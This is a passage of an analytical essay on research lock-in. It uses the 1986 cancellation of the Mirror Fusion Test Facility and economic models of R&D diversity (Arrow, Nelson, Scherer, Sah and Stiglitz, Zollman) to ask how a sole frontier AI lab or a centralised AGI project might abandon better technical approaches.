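# Research Lock-In When One Institution Controls a Scientific Frontier

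## Research lock-in and the prospect of a sole frontier AI lab

Research lock-in is a state in which a scientific field keeps to one approach because switching has become difficult or impossible, regardless of the merits of the alternatives. An approach is a distinct technical route to a goal, such as one type of reactor or one way of building AI systems. Any field can become locked in, but the risk takes a different form under a sole institution, which performs or funds so much of the work at a frontier that nobody else can seriously try an approach it rejects. This happened in American fusion research in 1986.

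A fusion reactor has to hold plasma, a gas of charged particles, at temperatures that would destroy any container. One way to do this is with magnetic fields. In the 1970s, most big laboratories worked on the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine of Soviet origin. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California preferred the magnetic mirror, a straight tube with stronger fields at both ends that push the plasma back in. Livermore began building a large Mirror Fusion Test Facility in 1977 and finished it in 1986 at a cost of $372 million, more than anything it had built before, according to the laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion*. *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility (MFTF-B)* (Karpenko, 1985) described the machine as a step up of more than tenfold from earlier mirror experiments and expected it to begin operating in 1988.

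It never did. Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility* recounts that the project shut down on 21 February 1986, the same day about 300 people came to its dedication ceremony. The Department of Energy had paid for the machine, and no other American sponsor could run one of that size. Other projects later took parts of it, and the rest went for scrap in 1998. Livermore's magnetic fusion researchers turned to tokamaks at Princeton and General Atomics.

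Accounts differ on why the department shut the machine down. Energy Secretary John Herrington, in a letter to the programme's director, blamed the deficit and conceded that the shutdown was "perhaps not the best use of our national talent and resources". Three years later The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reported that the department had dropped the machine for more promising tokamak designs. Both accounts may be true. The department made a defensible choice if tokamaks had already proved better, but if the only problem was money, it gave up on mirrors just before the experiment that could have tested them.

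### When a field should settle

Convergence is not a problem in itself, because money and talent are scarce and a field that pursued every approach indefinitely would finish none of them. Convergence is justified when a field settles on an approach because enough evidence favors it, as when computer makers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors after both had run in working machines. It is premature when the field settles on one approach before there is enough evidence to tell whether another is better.

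A field converges prematurely when it settles on an approach too early, and it is locked in when it can no longer switch to another. Either can happen without the other. A field can settle too early on an approach that turns out to be the best one, and lose nothing. It can also choose an approach for excellent reasons and then find, when new evidence arrives, that the people and machines needed for the alternative are gone. The harmful combination is an early, wrong choice that nobody can undo. It is unclear whether the mirror shutdown is an example, because the shutdown left unknown whether mirrors would have worked. Much of the historical evidence on lock-in has the same defect.

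Deciding when to settle involves a trade-off between exploration, which means trying uncertain options to learn about them, and exploitation, which means using the option that looks best now. Livermore's fusion group explored many devices in its first years after 1952, then put its effort into mirrors. The trade-off is hard for any manager because exploitation tends to bring benefits soon, while the benefits of exploration come late, if at all, and sometimes go to someone else.

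Outcomes can also be path dependent, meaning that they depend on early and possibly accidental events because each step makes the next one in the same direction easier. Much of the world's railway track has rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because early English lines took that width from colliery wagonways and later lines were built to connect with them. In research, trained people, instruments and software similarly make it easier to continue with an existing approach.

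A sponsor can resist path dependence through its research portfolio, the set of approaches it supports at one time and the share each receives. Around 1980, the Department of Energy's fusion portfolio had tokamaks as its main bet and mirrors as a hedge. Edwin Kintner, then a senior official in the department's energy research office, later told *Science* that the tokamak physicists needed "to have to look over their shoulders". Mirrors were a minority approach, meaning one that the institution's leadership does not expect to win. In a parallel-paths strategy, a sponsor supports several approaches to the same goal at once and chooses among them after early results. This works best with a stop rule, a condition set beforehand for dropping an approach. A federal deficit does not serve as a stop rule, because it gives no information about how well a fusion approach is working.

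### How an institution becomes the only one

Three routes lead to a sole institution, and they differ in whether outsiders may still try.

One is legal or commercial monopoly, which the American telephone company AT&T, with its research arm Bell Labs, held for most of the twentieth century. Outsiders can usually still do research under such a monopoly, but their results are of little use without the network or customers that the monopolist controls.

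State command blocks alternative research earlier, because a government that runs all the institutes, as the Soviet government did, can decide which lines of work exist. A researcher who disagrees has no other employer to go to.

The last route is cost, since a university could legally have built its own mirror machine but would have needed $372 million to do it. When one sponsor pays for the only facility, outsiders can still work on paper, in simulation and in small experiments, which is enough for some questions. These methods cannot resolve doubts about behaviour at full size, which were the whole reason for taking a tenfold step.

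### Proposals for a single AI project

Frontier AI labs are the organisations that build the most capable general AI models. At the end of 2026, several compete, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A sole lab is only a prospect, but people with some influence have proposed versions of it, and the idea is still debated. In September, *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) criticised the use of nuclear analogies in AI policy. A month later, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026) called for taking the technology away from its owners altogether. Advocates of a single project are mostly concerned with the race with China, security against theft, or safety. The safety arguments include the idea that fewer lines of work are easier to keep safe.

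The best-known call came in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All twelve members of the commission, which advises Congress, voted for the report. Its leading recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. The commission asked for multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX" rating, which gives priority in defence procurement, on items needed for AI development. The recommendation does not specify which research approaches to fund or who would choose them. When Axios (2025) asked what the project would involve, commissioner Michael Kuiken said it would have to work through contracts with AI companies and added, "We sort of left that to the executive branch". The wording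 allows many contractors, so the programme need not produce a sole institution. The priority rating could still make that outcome more likely, because the project would get chips before everyone else.

Hadshar and Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025) is a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It compares one project with several on racing, concentration of power, and the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Their best guess, which they hold loosely, is that a single project would be net bad because of the power it would concentrate. They say little about research. They list reduced innovation, which could result from having fewer projects, among the things that might slow the United States down against China, so they treat innovation as a matter of speed.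 They do not discuss whether a single project might go fast in the wrong direction, or who would be left to notice.

Their appendix is more relevant to lock-in because it discusses how a sole lab could arise without anyone decreeing one. Rising training costs push towards fewer projects. But if revenues are more than double the cost of training, a second project can enter, take half the market and still cover its costs. Antitrust law also pushes against monopoly. To limit the leader's advantage, Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a government could require it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. This would also give outsiders models to build on, though those models would be products of the leader's approach.

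In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes a project under direct US government control as given, without endorsing it, and looks for ways to make it less dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that each safety agenda have its own team, because nobody yet knows which will yield results, and that teams be able to merge behind one direction if it looks particularly promising. This parallel-paths design is sensible, but it covers only safety research. There is no corresponding recommendation on how the project should choose among ways of building the AI itself. The proposal also sets no standard of evidence for merging teams, so a lucky run of early results could shrink the portfolio as easily as a real finding could.

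Other parts of the same plan would affect the choice of approach without mentioning it. At set checkpoints, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that going further is safe, and a board would have to approve it by supermajority. There are good reasons to require successive approvals before work starts, but they would probably be harder to get for an unfamiliar approach with no test record than for a familiar one. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president steer essential supplies, might allow the government to claim so much computing power that frontier training elsewhere would effectively stop. How far the Act reaches is disputed.

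Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes the design that goes furthest towards a sole institution. The design is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Member countries would ban training runs above 10²⁷ computing operations unless the project approved them, and the project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The proposal explicitly aims for at least a short-term monopoly, so that the developer has room to slow down. Outsiders could go on experimenting below the threshold and develop approaches that can be shown to work with little compute, but they would need the project's permission to test any whose value appears only at scale.

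This design lists reduced innovation and abuse of power among the drawbacks of centralising, but it again has no provision on technical approaches. The choice of contractor would probably determine the technical approach, since each company brings its own methods. Choosing a contractor would take two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52 percent, could not do it alone. This threshold protects against a hasty choice, but it also makes a mistake hard to correct, because replacing the contractor would take two-thirds as well. The draft allows several contractors, which would leave room for parallel approaches, but does not require them. Forethought presents the work as unfinished and says in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that it does not currently plan to take most of it further.

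The plainest case for varied technical approaches comes from two critics of the Manhattan Project model, who do not want a sole lab. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) call for a public, civilian programme like Apollo that would run alongside the companies rather than replace them. They argue that private money leans heavily towards generative AI built on transformers, the neural-network design behind current language models. They therefore want government money to support alternatives, partly because one might work better and partly so that China does not reach AGI first by a different approach.

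The plans for a single project probably contain so little on research lock-in because they focus on who controls AGI and whether it is safe. They mostly assume that it can be built by applying more computing power to roughly the present methods. If those methods are sufficient, the omission matters little. If they stall or prove hard to make safe, a project with a legal monopoly would need to have kept other approaches in development, and none of these designs makes anyone responsible for doing that for the core technology.

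Nobody has yet observed a sole frontier AI lab, so evidence on how one would treat competing approaches has to come from elsewhere. Formal models can show that a mechanism is coherent, for instance that a monopolist could have reason to neglect a second approach, and under what conditions, but not how often those conditions hold. Experiments and statistical comparisons of funders give more direct evidence of cause and effect, but mostly for grants far smaller than the cost of a frontier training run, in fields where a rejected applicant can go to another funder. Bell's loss of its exclusive position is a natural experiment, because it changed conditions for some groups and not others, and researchers can compare the two. It involved a real monopolist, but only one industry in one period. The records of Bell Labs, the US national laboratories, Soviet science and single-sponsor megaprojects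 let a reader follow decisions step by step, but historians tend to pick the famous cases, and the losing approach rarely got the trial that would have shown its worth. Measurements of AI research today can establish how varied the field is while several labs compete, but they give only weak evidence of how much of that variety one lab would keep.

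## Economic models of how a monopolist chooses research projects

A sole institution could run several approaches at once, as a group of rival firms would, and also stop its teams from repeating each other's work. Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002), in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, begin with antitrust officials' worry that fewer firms will mean fewer approaches. They note that it is not obvious why a single organisation cannot "do everything a group of firms can do" and coordinate as well.

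In the simplest case, a project either succeeds or fails, one success is as good as several, and the research budget is fixed. Farrell and colleagues show that a monopolist would then divide the money among projects in the same way as a government that cared only about public benefit, because both would maximise the chance that at least one project succeeds. If the monopolist also chose the budget, it would probably set it too low, because customers receive part of the benefit of cheaper production. Any bias against variety must come from something this simple case leaves out.

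### When the number of firms makes no difference

In 1987 the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz described a market in which the number of firms does not affect the number of research projects. The firms sell identical products and undercut each other until none of them makes a profit (Bertrand competition). Each firm can run as many projects as it likes. Every project has the same independent chance of cutting production costs, and firms keep successful methods secret.

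Farrell and colleagues state two conditions for this result. First, a success must be worth nothing if any other project has also succeeded, no matter who owns the other project. That holds here because two successful firms would compete the gain away. Second, a lone success must be worth the same however many rivals the winner has. When both conditions hold, a firm considering one more project needs to know only how many projects the industry is running, not who runs them.

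For example, suppose each project costs 5 and has a one in ten chance of success, and a lone success is worth 100. The first project is worth 10 on average. The second pays only if the first fails, so it is worth 9, and each further project is worth a tenth less than the one before. The seventh is worth 5.3 but the eighth only 4.8, which is less than its cost, so the industry runs seven projects whether it has two firms or seven. In general, if a project succeeds with probability ρ and costs m, and a lone success earns π, the number of projects is the largest K for which ρ(1 − ρ)ᴷ⁻¹π is at least m, regardless of the number of firms.

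Farrell and colleagues found that the result does not hold under other kinds of competition. If firms fix prices as a cartel and share sales equally, a firm that succeeds in lowering its costs earns more on its own sales, even if other firms have succeeded too. More firms can then mean more projects or fewer, depending on the numbers assumed. The public never gains from the extra firms in this example, because each successful method is used for only one firm's share of the output.

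They also tried Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. A firm gains from success even when a rival also succeeds, which encourages more projects across the industry. But each firm sells less as the number of rivals grows, so it gains less from cheaper production. In their numerical example, the total number of projects peaks at four firms and then declines, while expected public benefit keeps rising up to six firms because prices keep falling.

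The part of that curve with the fewest firms matters most for a sole institution. Their formula gives about ten projects for a single firm, nearly 18 for two and a little over 23 for four. The second firm therefore adds more projects than all later entrants combined. The exact figures depend on the example, but Gilbert found a similar pattern in a later paper, *Competition, Mergers, and R&D Diversity*. In that paper's model, mergers often but not always reduce the number of projects, and the effect shrinks quickly as the number of remaining rivals grows.

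### What the monopolist already earns

The 1987 result does not generally extend to an industry with only one firm. Under Bertrand competition, a firm earns nothing until it innovates, because rivals undercut it. A monopolist already earns a profit, which the profit from a new method would replace. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, identified this difference, now called the replacement effect. If a monopolist's profits are P before an invention and P′ after it, the monopolist gains only P′ − P. An outside inventor who licenses a sufficiently large improvement to a competitive industry can collect all of P′.

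This can greatly change the number of projects. In the example above, suppose a monopolist already earns 40 and would earn 100 after a success. The prize is now 60, so the first project is worth 6, the second 5.4 and the third 4.9. The monopolist runs two projects where competing firms would run seven, and the chance of at least one success falls from 52% to 19%.

Arrow's argument is limited by his assumption that only the monopolist could invent. He considered a dominant firm that entrants could challenge to be closer to competition than to monopoly. The effect is also proportionally smaller for larger inventions. If success would bring in 1,000 instead of 100, giving up 40 in existing profits hardly affects the decision. A sole AI lab with large revenues from its current models would have less reason than a newcomer to fund a slightly better approach, but almost as much reason to fund one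 that transformed its business. A government sponsor has no profits to protect, so the argument does not apply to it directly.

The models so far treat projects as interchangeable gambles. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) instead models rival approaches, exactly one of which will work. All look equally promising beforehand, but some cost more to try than others, and every firm that tries the right one gets the innovation. Cheap approaches therefore attract several firms, even though those firms will have to share the market if they succeed, while expensive approaches attract fewer firms or none.

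When two firms merge in Letina's model, variety and duplication both fall or stay the same, though this need not hold if the merger also makes the firms more efficient. Less duplication saves money, but it also leaves fewer firms able to sell the new product, which keeps prices up. It may also lower the chance of technical success. The model leaves this out because Letina assumed that any firm that tried the right approach would get it to work. A real team can fail at a sound approach through poor execution, in which case a second attempt is useful.

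Letina's motivating case was the merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which the US Department of Justice blocked in 1998. It would have left the Department of Defense with two suppliers of military aircraft and electronics instead of three. Because the Defense Department paid for most of the research, officials worried less about the amount of spending than about losing a separate source of ideas. The case shows that a single sponsor can value having several organisations do research, even when it pays for most of the work.

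### Rivals who choose the same approach

Competition is also biased against variety. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) modelled a race between two research teams in which the winner takes the whole reward, roughly as a patent holder or the first scientist to publish does. They found that the teams choose projects that are too similar.

For example, suppose two teams are competing for a prize. The most promising approach has a 50% chance of working, and it works either for everyone who tries it or for nobody. Another approach costs the same and has an independent 30% chance. If both teams take the more promising approach, each can expect a quarter of the prize. If one team switched, it would win outright 15% of the time and share the prize another 15% of the time, so it could expect 22.5% of the prize. It therefore doesn't switch, although the other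 team would benefit from no longer having to share the prize every time the first approach worked. A manager in charge of both teams would order the switch, because it would raise the chance of a solution from 50% to 65%.

Dasgupta and Maskin also found that competing teams spend too much trying to win and, in many cases, take too much risk. This is consistent with their finding about similarity, because every team can take a large risk on the same thing.

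These results are compatible with Letina's because they come from a different comparison. Dasgupta and Maskin compared two rivals with an ideal planner who wants the best outcome for society, while Letina compared markets with more and fewer profit-seeking firms. Rivals can choose more similar projects than a planner would like and still cover more approaches than a monopolist. A sole institution improves on competition only if it behaves more like the planner, and legal control over every team does not by itself give it the planner's goals.

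Rivalry can also produce too much variety. Farrell and colleagues considered patents on two routes to the same improvement. A firm that expects to succeed on one route has a reason to pursue the other as well, to prevent a competitor from patenting it. The second success protects the firm's monopoly but does not benefit society. An institution that faces no possible entrant would not have this reason to explore the second route.

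Arrow also argued for central coordination on the grounds that preferences among lines of research should be weak at the beginning. A field should therefore start with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as evidence accumulates, basing each decision on everything that anyone has learned so far. Competing firms have good reasons to hide their results from each other, whereas a sole institution could share results among all its teams. It might still fund too little variety at the start.

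### Trying approaches in parallel or one after another

Arrow's advice leaves open how many approaches a sponsor should support at the start. The economist Richard Nelson worked out an example in 1961, which Scherer (2011) retells in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft and has several possible designs. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40% chance that the test reveals a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to become a working aircraft. Otherwise the design is poor, and turning it into a working aircraft takes another $100 million and 50 months.

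With a single prototype, the expected cost is $10 million plus 40% of $50 million plus 60% of $100 million, or $90 million. The same calculation gives an expected time of 58 months. A second prototype adds $10 million at the start but cuts the chance of having only poor designs from 60% to 36%. The expected cost falls to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months. A third prototype saves more time but raises the expected cost. Nelson found that three were best if each month of delay cost $1 million.

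Scherer objected that Nelson had considered only prototypes built at the same time. The air force could build one, stop it if the test went badly, and then build another. If it tried up to three designs this way and accepted the third whatever the result, the expected cost would be $80.4 million, less than under any of the parallel plans, but the expected time would rise to 65.7 months.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if delay costs $1 million a month |
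|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two in parallel | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three in parallel | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four in parallel | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three in series | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

At Nelson's price for delay, building three prototypes in parallel is still the cheapest plan. The series plan becomes cheaper than any parallel plan when a month of delay costs less than about half a million dollars. A sole institution with no rival close behind may well put a low price on delay, which would give it a sound reason to try approaches one at a time.

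However, the series plan requires the second and third designs to still be available when their turn comes, 20 or 40 months later. The example assumes that keeping them available costs nothing. In a real field, the people who know how to pursue an approach may leave when their funding stops, as Livermore's mirror researchers did when they turned to tokamaks. A sponsor that plans to try approaches in series therefore has to spend money to keep the untried ones available, which reduces the saving. If it doesn't, it can easily end up testing only one design.

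In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, written for the US Air Force, Nelson (1959) argued that pursuing several approaches in parallel is most worthwhile when the sponsor seeks a large technical advance, is quite unsure which alternative is best, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. Scherer calculated that a sponsor should try more approaches when success would be worth more and when each attempt is less likely to succeed. This helps explain why American officials initially backed five ways of producing the material for an atomic bomb.

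Scherer also found that a mixture of parallel and series trials often does better than either extreme. In one calculation, each trial had a 1% chance of success, as in the early search for a drug. A sponsor that had to run all its trials at once would choose 108 of them and succeed 66% of the time. With two rounds, it would plan up to 174 trials and succeed 83% of the time, because a success in the first round would let it cancel the second. The expected time rose from 1 year to 1.42 years. Two rounds were substantially more profitable than one, but further rounds added little profit.

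Of Nelson's conditions, the one on prototype cost is probably the hardest to meet at a frontier. Charles Hitch of the RAND Corporation, in a comment printed with Arrow's chapter, described how rising costs had changed military aviation. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes with their own money and the Army Air Corps flew them against each other. By the time Hitch was writing, a new vehicle cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, and the Air Force usually picked a winner from drawings. Companies tended to be optimistic about performance and cost at that stage, and the Air Force tended to favour the more optimistic proposals. Competition ended once it had chosen. Hitch thought the resulting inefficiencies were serious but had no practical alternative to offer.

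As full-size tests become more expensive, a sponsor settles on an approach earlier and with weaker evidence. This could plausibly lead to premature convergence even if the sponsor is not hostile to new ideas. If experiments with small models predict how an approach will perform in a large one, a frontier AI lab can run many cheap prototypes. If they do not, each real test costs a large fraction of the whole project's budget, and the case for pursuing several approaches in parallel is much weaker.

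Running several projects also does not guarantee variety. Scherer's calculations mostly treated trials as independent, but Scherer warned that this assumption could fail when one organisation launches many trials while favoring certain broad technical approaches. The trials then tend to produce the same results, so the organisation gets less for its money than the number of projects would suggest.

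### How approval layers filter projects

The models above treat a firm as a single decision maker, but in practice a proposal passes through several people who can each make mistakes. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of arranging these people. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from one reviewer and then from the next. In a polyarchy, several decision makers can each accept a project independently, so another can still accept a project that the first rejects. If a single bureau rejects an idea, nobody uses it, whereas in a market another firm may pick it up, whether the idea is good or bad.

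The difference grows quickly with the number of reviewers. Suppose each reviewer passes a good project 80% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If a project must pass four layers of approval, a good one has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of surviving and a bad one has less than a 1% chance. If four independent sponsors can each approve the same project, all four reject a good one only 0.2% of the time, but at least one approves a bad one 76% of the time.

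| Rule for four reviewers | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All four must agree (approval layers) | 41% | 0.8% |
| At least three must agree | 82% | 8% |
| At least two must agree | 97% | 35% |
| Any one is enough (independent sponsors) | 99.8% | 76% |

Neither extreme is always better. If one proposal in five is good, four sponsors do better than four layers of approval when a good project gains more than about five times what a bad one loses. A small experiment that might open up a new field could easily meet that threshold. A $372 million machine might not, so it would be reasonable to ask several people to check the plans.

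A sole institution could adopt the rules in the middle rows without creating any rivals. Sah and Stiglitz describe the same trade-off for such voting rules in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988): a committee that requires wider agreement accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. In this example, letting a project go ahead over one objection doubles the share of good projects that pass, but also lets through 8% of the bad ones. It also means that all four reviewers may have to look at every proposal, whereas a hierarchy can stop at the first rejection.

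Adding approval layers can increase the number of projects firms fund. Farrell and colleagues added such layers to the Bertrand model, using an example in which 20% of proposals are good and a reviewer passes 60% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones. An approved project costs 5, and a good one has a 10% chance of success. If reviews are free, their formula gives about ten projects with no review and between 22 and 23 with three layers, because firms are more confident in the projects they fund. With more layers, the number slowly falls because approved projects are good enough that the industry needs fewer of them. The chance of at least one success still rises with each layer, so a smaller portfolio can reflect better selection.

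The result is very different if each review costs 0.8, because firms must pay to review the proposals they reject as well as those they accept. For each project that goes ahead, reviews cost about 1.8 with one layer, 5.8 with two and 13.9 with three. By the same formula, the industry runs about ten projects with no review, between seven and eight with one layer, one with two and none with three. The chance of success falls too. More layers therefore reduce the number of projects when reviews are expensive. They also do so when the prize is so large that firms are already running many projects and better selection lets them stop sooner, but in that case success does not become less likely.

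Farrell and colleagues also asked how many layers of management approval a firm would choose. A larger reward for success makes careful selection more worthwhile, and a firm with more projects can spread the fixed cost of each layer over more of them. In their cartel example, having fewer firms increases both the reward and the number of projects per firm, so firms choose more layers. They present this argument as a heuristic, but it suggests that a monopolist could have sensible reasons to add layers that make it harder to persuade.

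The effect on a scientific frontier may be worse than the model implies. Farrell and colleagues assumed an unlimited supply of projects, so a firm that rejects a good one can find another just like it. They acknowledge that mistaken rejections would be costly if good projects were scarce. A frontier may have only three or four serious approaches. If only one is good, and the four layers in the first example each judge it once, the institution has a 59% chance of never trying it.

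### Beliefs, careers and sunk costs

The approval calculation depends heavily on reviewers and sponsors making mistakes independently. If four reviewers have the same training and always reach the same verdict, four layers of review pass the same 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones as a single layer. Four sponsors who always agree are likewise equivalent to one. A field with many funders can therefore be less varied than it looks, and a sole institution can be more varied than it looks if its reviewers disagree. The models take the amount of agreement as given, and do not cover how a belief spreads from a director to a review panel or why people who work together for years come to trust the same kind of evidence.

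A firm that benefits from variety has a reason to protect it after a merger. *Shedding Some Light on the Dark Matter of Competition* examines management research to see whether firms can do so. That research treats independent units within a company as important for innovation but finds serious problems in putting the idea into practice. The article concludes that competition authorities cannot presume that variety inside one firm will replace variety lost between firms. This is the practical answer to Farrell and colleagues' initial puzzle. One organisation may be able to do everything that several could, but it has to keep some of its people independent of its management.

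Career incentives make that difficult. Farrell and colleagues consider staff incentives, but mainly the risk that researchers will propose interesting projects with no commercial promise. For lock-in, the more important risk may be that researchers whose promotion depends on supporting the leadership's favourite approach may never propose an alternative. Even a generous approval system would then have no alternatives to consider. In a field with several employers, those researchers could take their ideas to another employer.

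Sunk costs, meaning money already spent that can't be recovered, also have no effect on decisions in these models. In Scherer's series plan, the air force abandons a disappointing prototype as soon as it sees the test results. The plan leaves out pressures to continue, such as a director whose reputation depends on the prototype or a town that depends on the factory. Past spending can be a legitimate reason to continue if it bought equipment that makes the next step cheaper, but outsiders can't easily distinguish this from reluctance to admit a mistake. The models also keep each approach's chances of success fixed, whereas in practice researchers revise their estimates through repeated trials and learn little about an approach that nobody is trying.

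## Models of how a better approach gets abandoned

A funder that learns from trials can still abandon the better of two approaches, because the first few results may be misleading. Suppose approach A is familiar and succeeds half the time. Approach B is new, and its success rate is equally likely to be 70% or 30%. The funder tries B, updates its estimate after each trial, and drops B as soon as it looks worse than A. The funder has no existing profits to protect and needs no outside approval. The calculation below is an original illustration, not a published result, but it uses only standard facts about random walks.

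One success and one failure cancel out as evidence about B, so only the difference between the number of successes and the number of failures matters. When the numbers are equal, B looks exactly as good as A. The first time failures outnumber successes, the funder's estimate of B's success rate falls from 50% to 42%, and the funder drops B.

Suppose B is the better approach, and let x be the probability that failures ever outnumber successes. There is a 30% chance that the first trial fails, which puts failures ahead. If it succeeds, failures must first equal successes and then exceed them, and each of these steps has probability x. So x = 0.3 + 0.7x². The solutions are 1 and 3/7, and the smaller one applies because successes tend to outnumber failures by a growing margin over time. The funder therefore abandons the better approach about 43% of the time. In 70% of those cases, it does so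 after a single failed trial.

The funder never corrects the error, because from then on it uses only A, and results with A carry no information about B. When it drops B, the funder still thinks there is a 30% chance that B is better. Dropping B makes sense if only the next trial counts, but it ignores what the funder could learn from further trials.

### Patience and plurality

One remedy is to have three funders who run their own trials and decide independently. The better approach disappears only if all three drop it, which happens with probability (3/7)³, or about 8%. A single funder can get the same protection by waiting to drop the approach until failures outnumber successes by three, because the failures' lead must then grow by one three times, each with probability 3/7.

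Both remedies require more trials if B is the worse approach. The lead of failures over successes then grows by an average of 0.4 per trial, so it takes an average of 2.5 trials to reach one and 7.5 to reach three. Three separate funders also use an average of 7.5 trials in total.

| Who decides, and when they drop B | Chance of dropping B if it is better | Average trials of B if it is worse |
|---|---|---|
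| One funder, when failures lead by one | 43% | 2.5 |
| One funder, when failures lead by two | 18% | 5 |
| One funder, when failures lead by three | 8% | 7.5 |
| Three independent funders, each when failures lead by one | 8% | 7.5 in total |
| Three funders who pool every result and decide together, when failures lead by one | 43% | 2.5 |

A sole institution therefore need not be more likely to lose the better approach than a field with three funders, if it is patient enough. Both face the risk shown in the last row, where three teams that share one judgement are as likely to lose the better approach as a single team.

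If B is worse, the patient funder's five additional trials yield about one fewer success than they would have with A. If B is better, the funder gains one extra success for every five trials it runs from then on. Waiting for a lead of three produces more successes on average if at least 15 trials remain when the impatient funder gives up.

But being one patient funder is harder than being one of several independent funders. When B's failures outnumber its successes by two, the patient funder estimates that B succeeds only 36% of the time, yet must keep funding it. None of the three independent funders has to support an approach it believes is worse. They also stop sooner when B is the worse approach. If each runs one trial per round, the last of them gives up on B after about five rounds on average, while the patient funder takes 7.5. A sole institution that relies on patience needs a way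 to keep funding an approach it currently estimates to be worse, and to resist complaints from people who could have used the money for A.

### Sharing results among scientists

The three funders in the example are independent partly because they do not see each other's results. The philosopher Zollman (2007) simulated communities of scientists and found that, in some circumstances, communities were more reliable when their members knew less about their colleagues' experiments. These communities also took longer to reach the right answer.

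*How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) reviews this model and its successors. Each simulated scientist assigns each of several options a probability of being the best and always tries the one that currently looks best. Scientists then update these probabilities using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. If everyone is connected, a run of misleading results can turn the whole community against the better option, and nobody then collects the data that would change their minds. With fewer connections, some scientists don't see the misleading results and continue testing the better option. Zollman called this benefit transient diversity, meaning that a community pursues several options long enough to test them before agreeing on one.

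Zollman's example was the peptic ulcer. In the early twentieth century, researchers disagreed about whether ulcers were caused mainly by stomach acid or by bacteria. A 1954 study by Palmer persuaded them that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and the acid theory prevailed until Warren and Marshall's work in the 1980s. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) analysed the texts of the research literature to test the received view that Palmer's study was the main reason. That question is one for historians, so the case is safer as an illustration of the model than as evidence for it.

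The model is also less general than it first appeared. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016; in print 2017) varied its parameters and found that having fewer connections helps only when the problem is hard, for instance because the options are difficult to tell apart. When the problem is easy, nearly every community finds the right answer, and withholding results only slows it down. Even in the hard cases, limiting connections restricts information exactly when good data are scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation".

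Their objection is convincing for science as a whole, where few people can tell beforehand whether a problem is hard in the relevant way. It matters less for a sole institution at a frontier, where most problems are probably hard. Arrow considered it an advantage of central coordination that all teams share their results. Zollman's model suggests that this sharing also has a drawback when every team acts on the results in the same way. The drawback arises because everyone chooses the option that looks best, so an institution could share all its results and still avoid it by assigning some people to the option that looks less promising.

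Wu and O'Connor prefer that funders put most of the money into the most promising theories and reserve smaller amounts for others, with long-term grants for groups that would otherwise lose support. They also want some compensation for these researchers, who are less likely to get credit for a discovery. They reject limits on communication as a general policy but accept them for short periods. In the Event Horizon Telescope project, four teams worked in isolation on images of the same black hole, each with its own method, before comparing them. The similarity of the images increased confidence in the result because the teams could not have copied each other's mistakes. The project protected several methods of testing one theory rather than several theories, but it shows that a single project can keep its teams apart for a while.

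An experiment by Derex and Boyd, which Wu and O'Connor also describe, found a comparable effect in people. Groups of six built technologies step by step, and an early choice could close off later ones. Groups whose members all saw each other's innovations failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while less connected groups reached them much more often. Other researchers have found that less connected groups are generally worse at solving problems, so the result seems to depend on the task.

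Diversity also does harm when it lasts too long. In several of these models, some stubbornness or mild confirmation bias helps a community by keeping unpopular options under consideration, but more of either splits the community into groups that never agree, leaving some members using the worse option indefinitely. Patient funders face the same risk if they have no rule for when to stop.

Scientists sometimes spread out across approaches without being told to. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that the pursuit of credit could produce this division of labour, because a less promising approach has fewer people competing to succeed with it. This effect begins only once the favourite approach is crowded. In the earlier example, two teams both chose an approach with a 50% chance of success over an independent one with a 30% chance. If a third team joined them, each could expect a sixth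 of the prize, or 16.7%, while a team that switched could expect 20%, so one would switch. A sole institution that assigns its staff to projects and shares credit among them loses this effect and has to create variety deliberately.

### Approaches that improve with use

The models so far leave out path dependence. An approach usually improves with use, as engineers fix its faults and users adapt to it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) examines competition between two technologies under these conditions, which economists call increasing returns.

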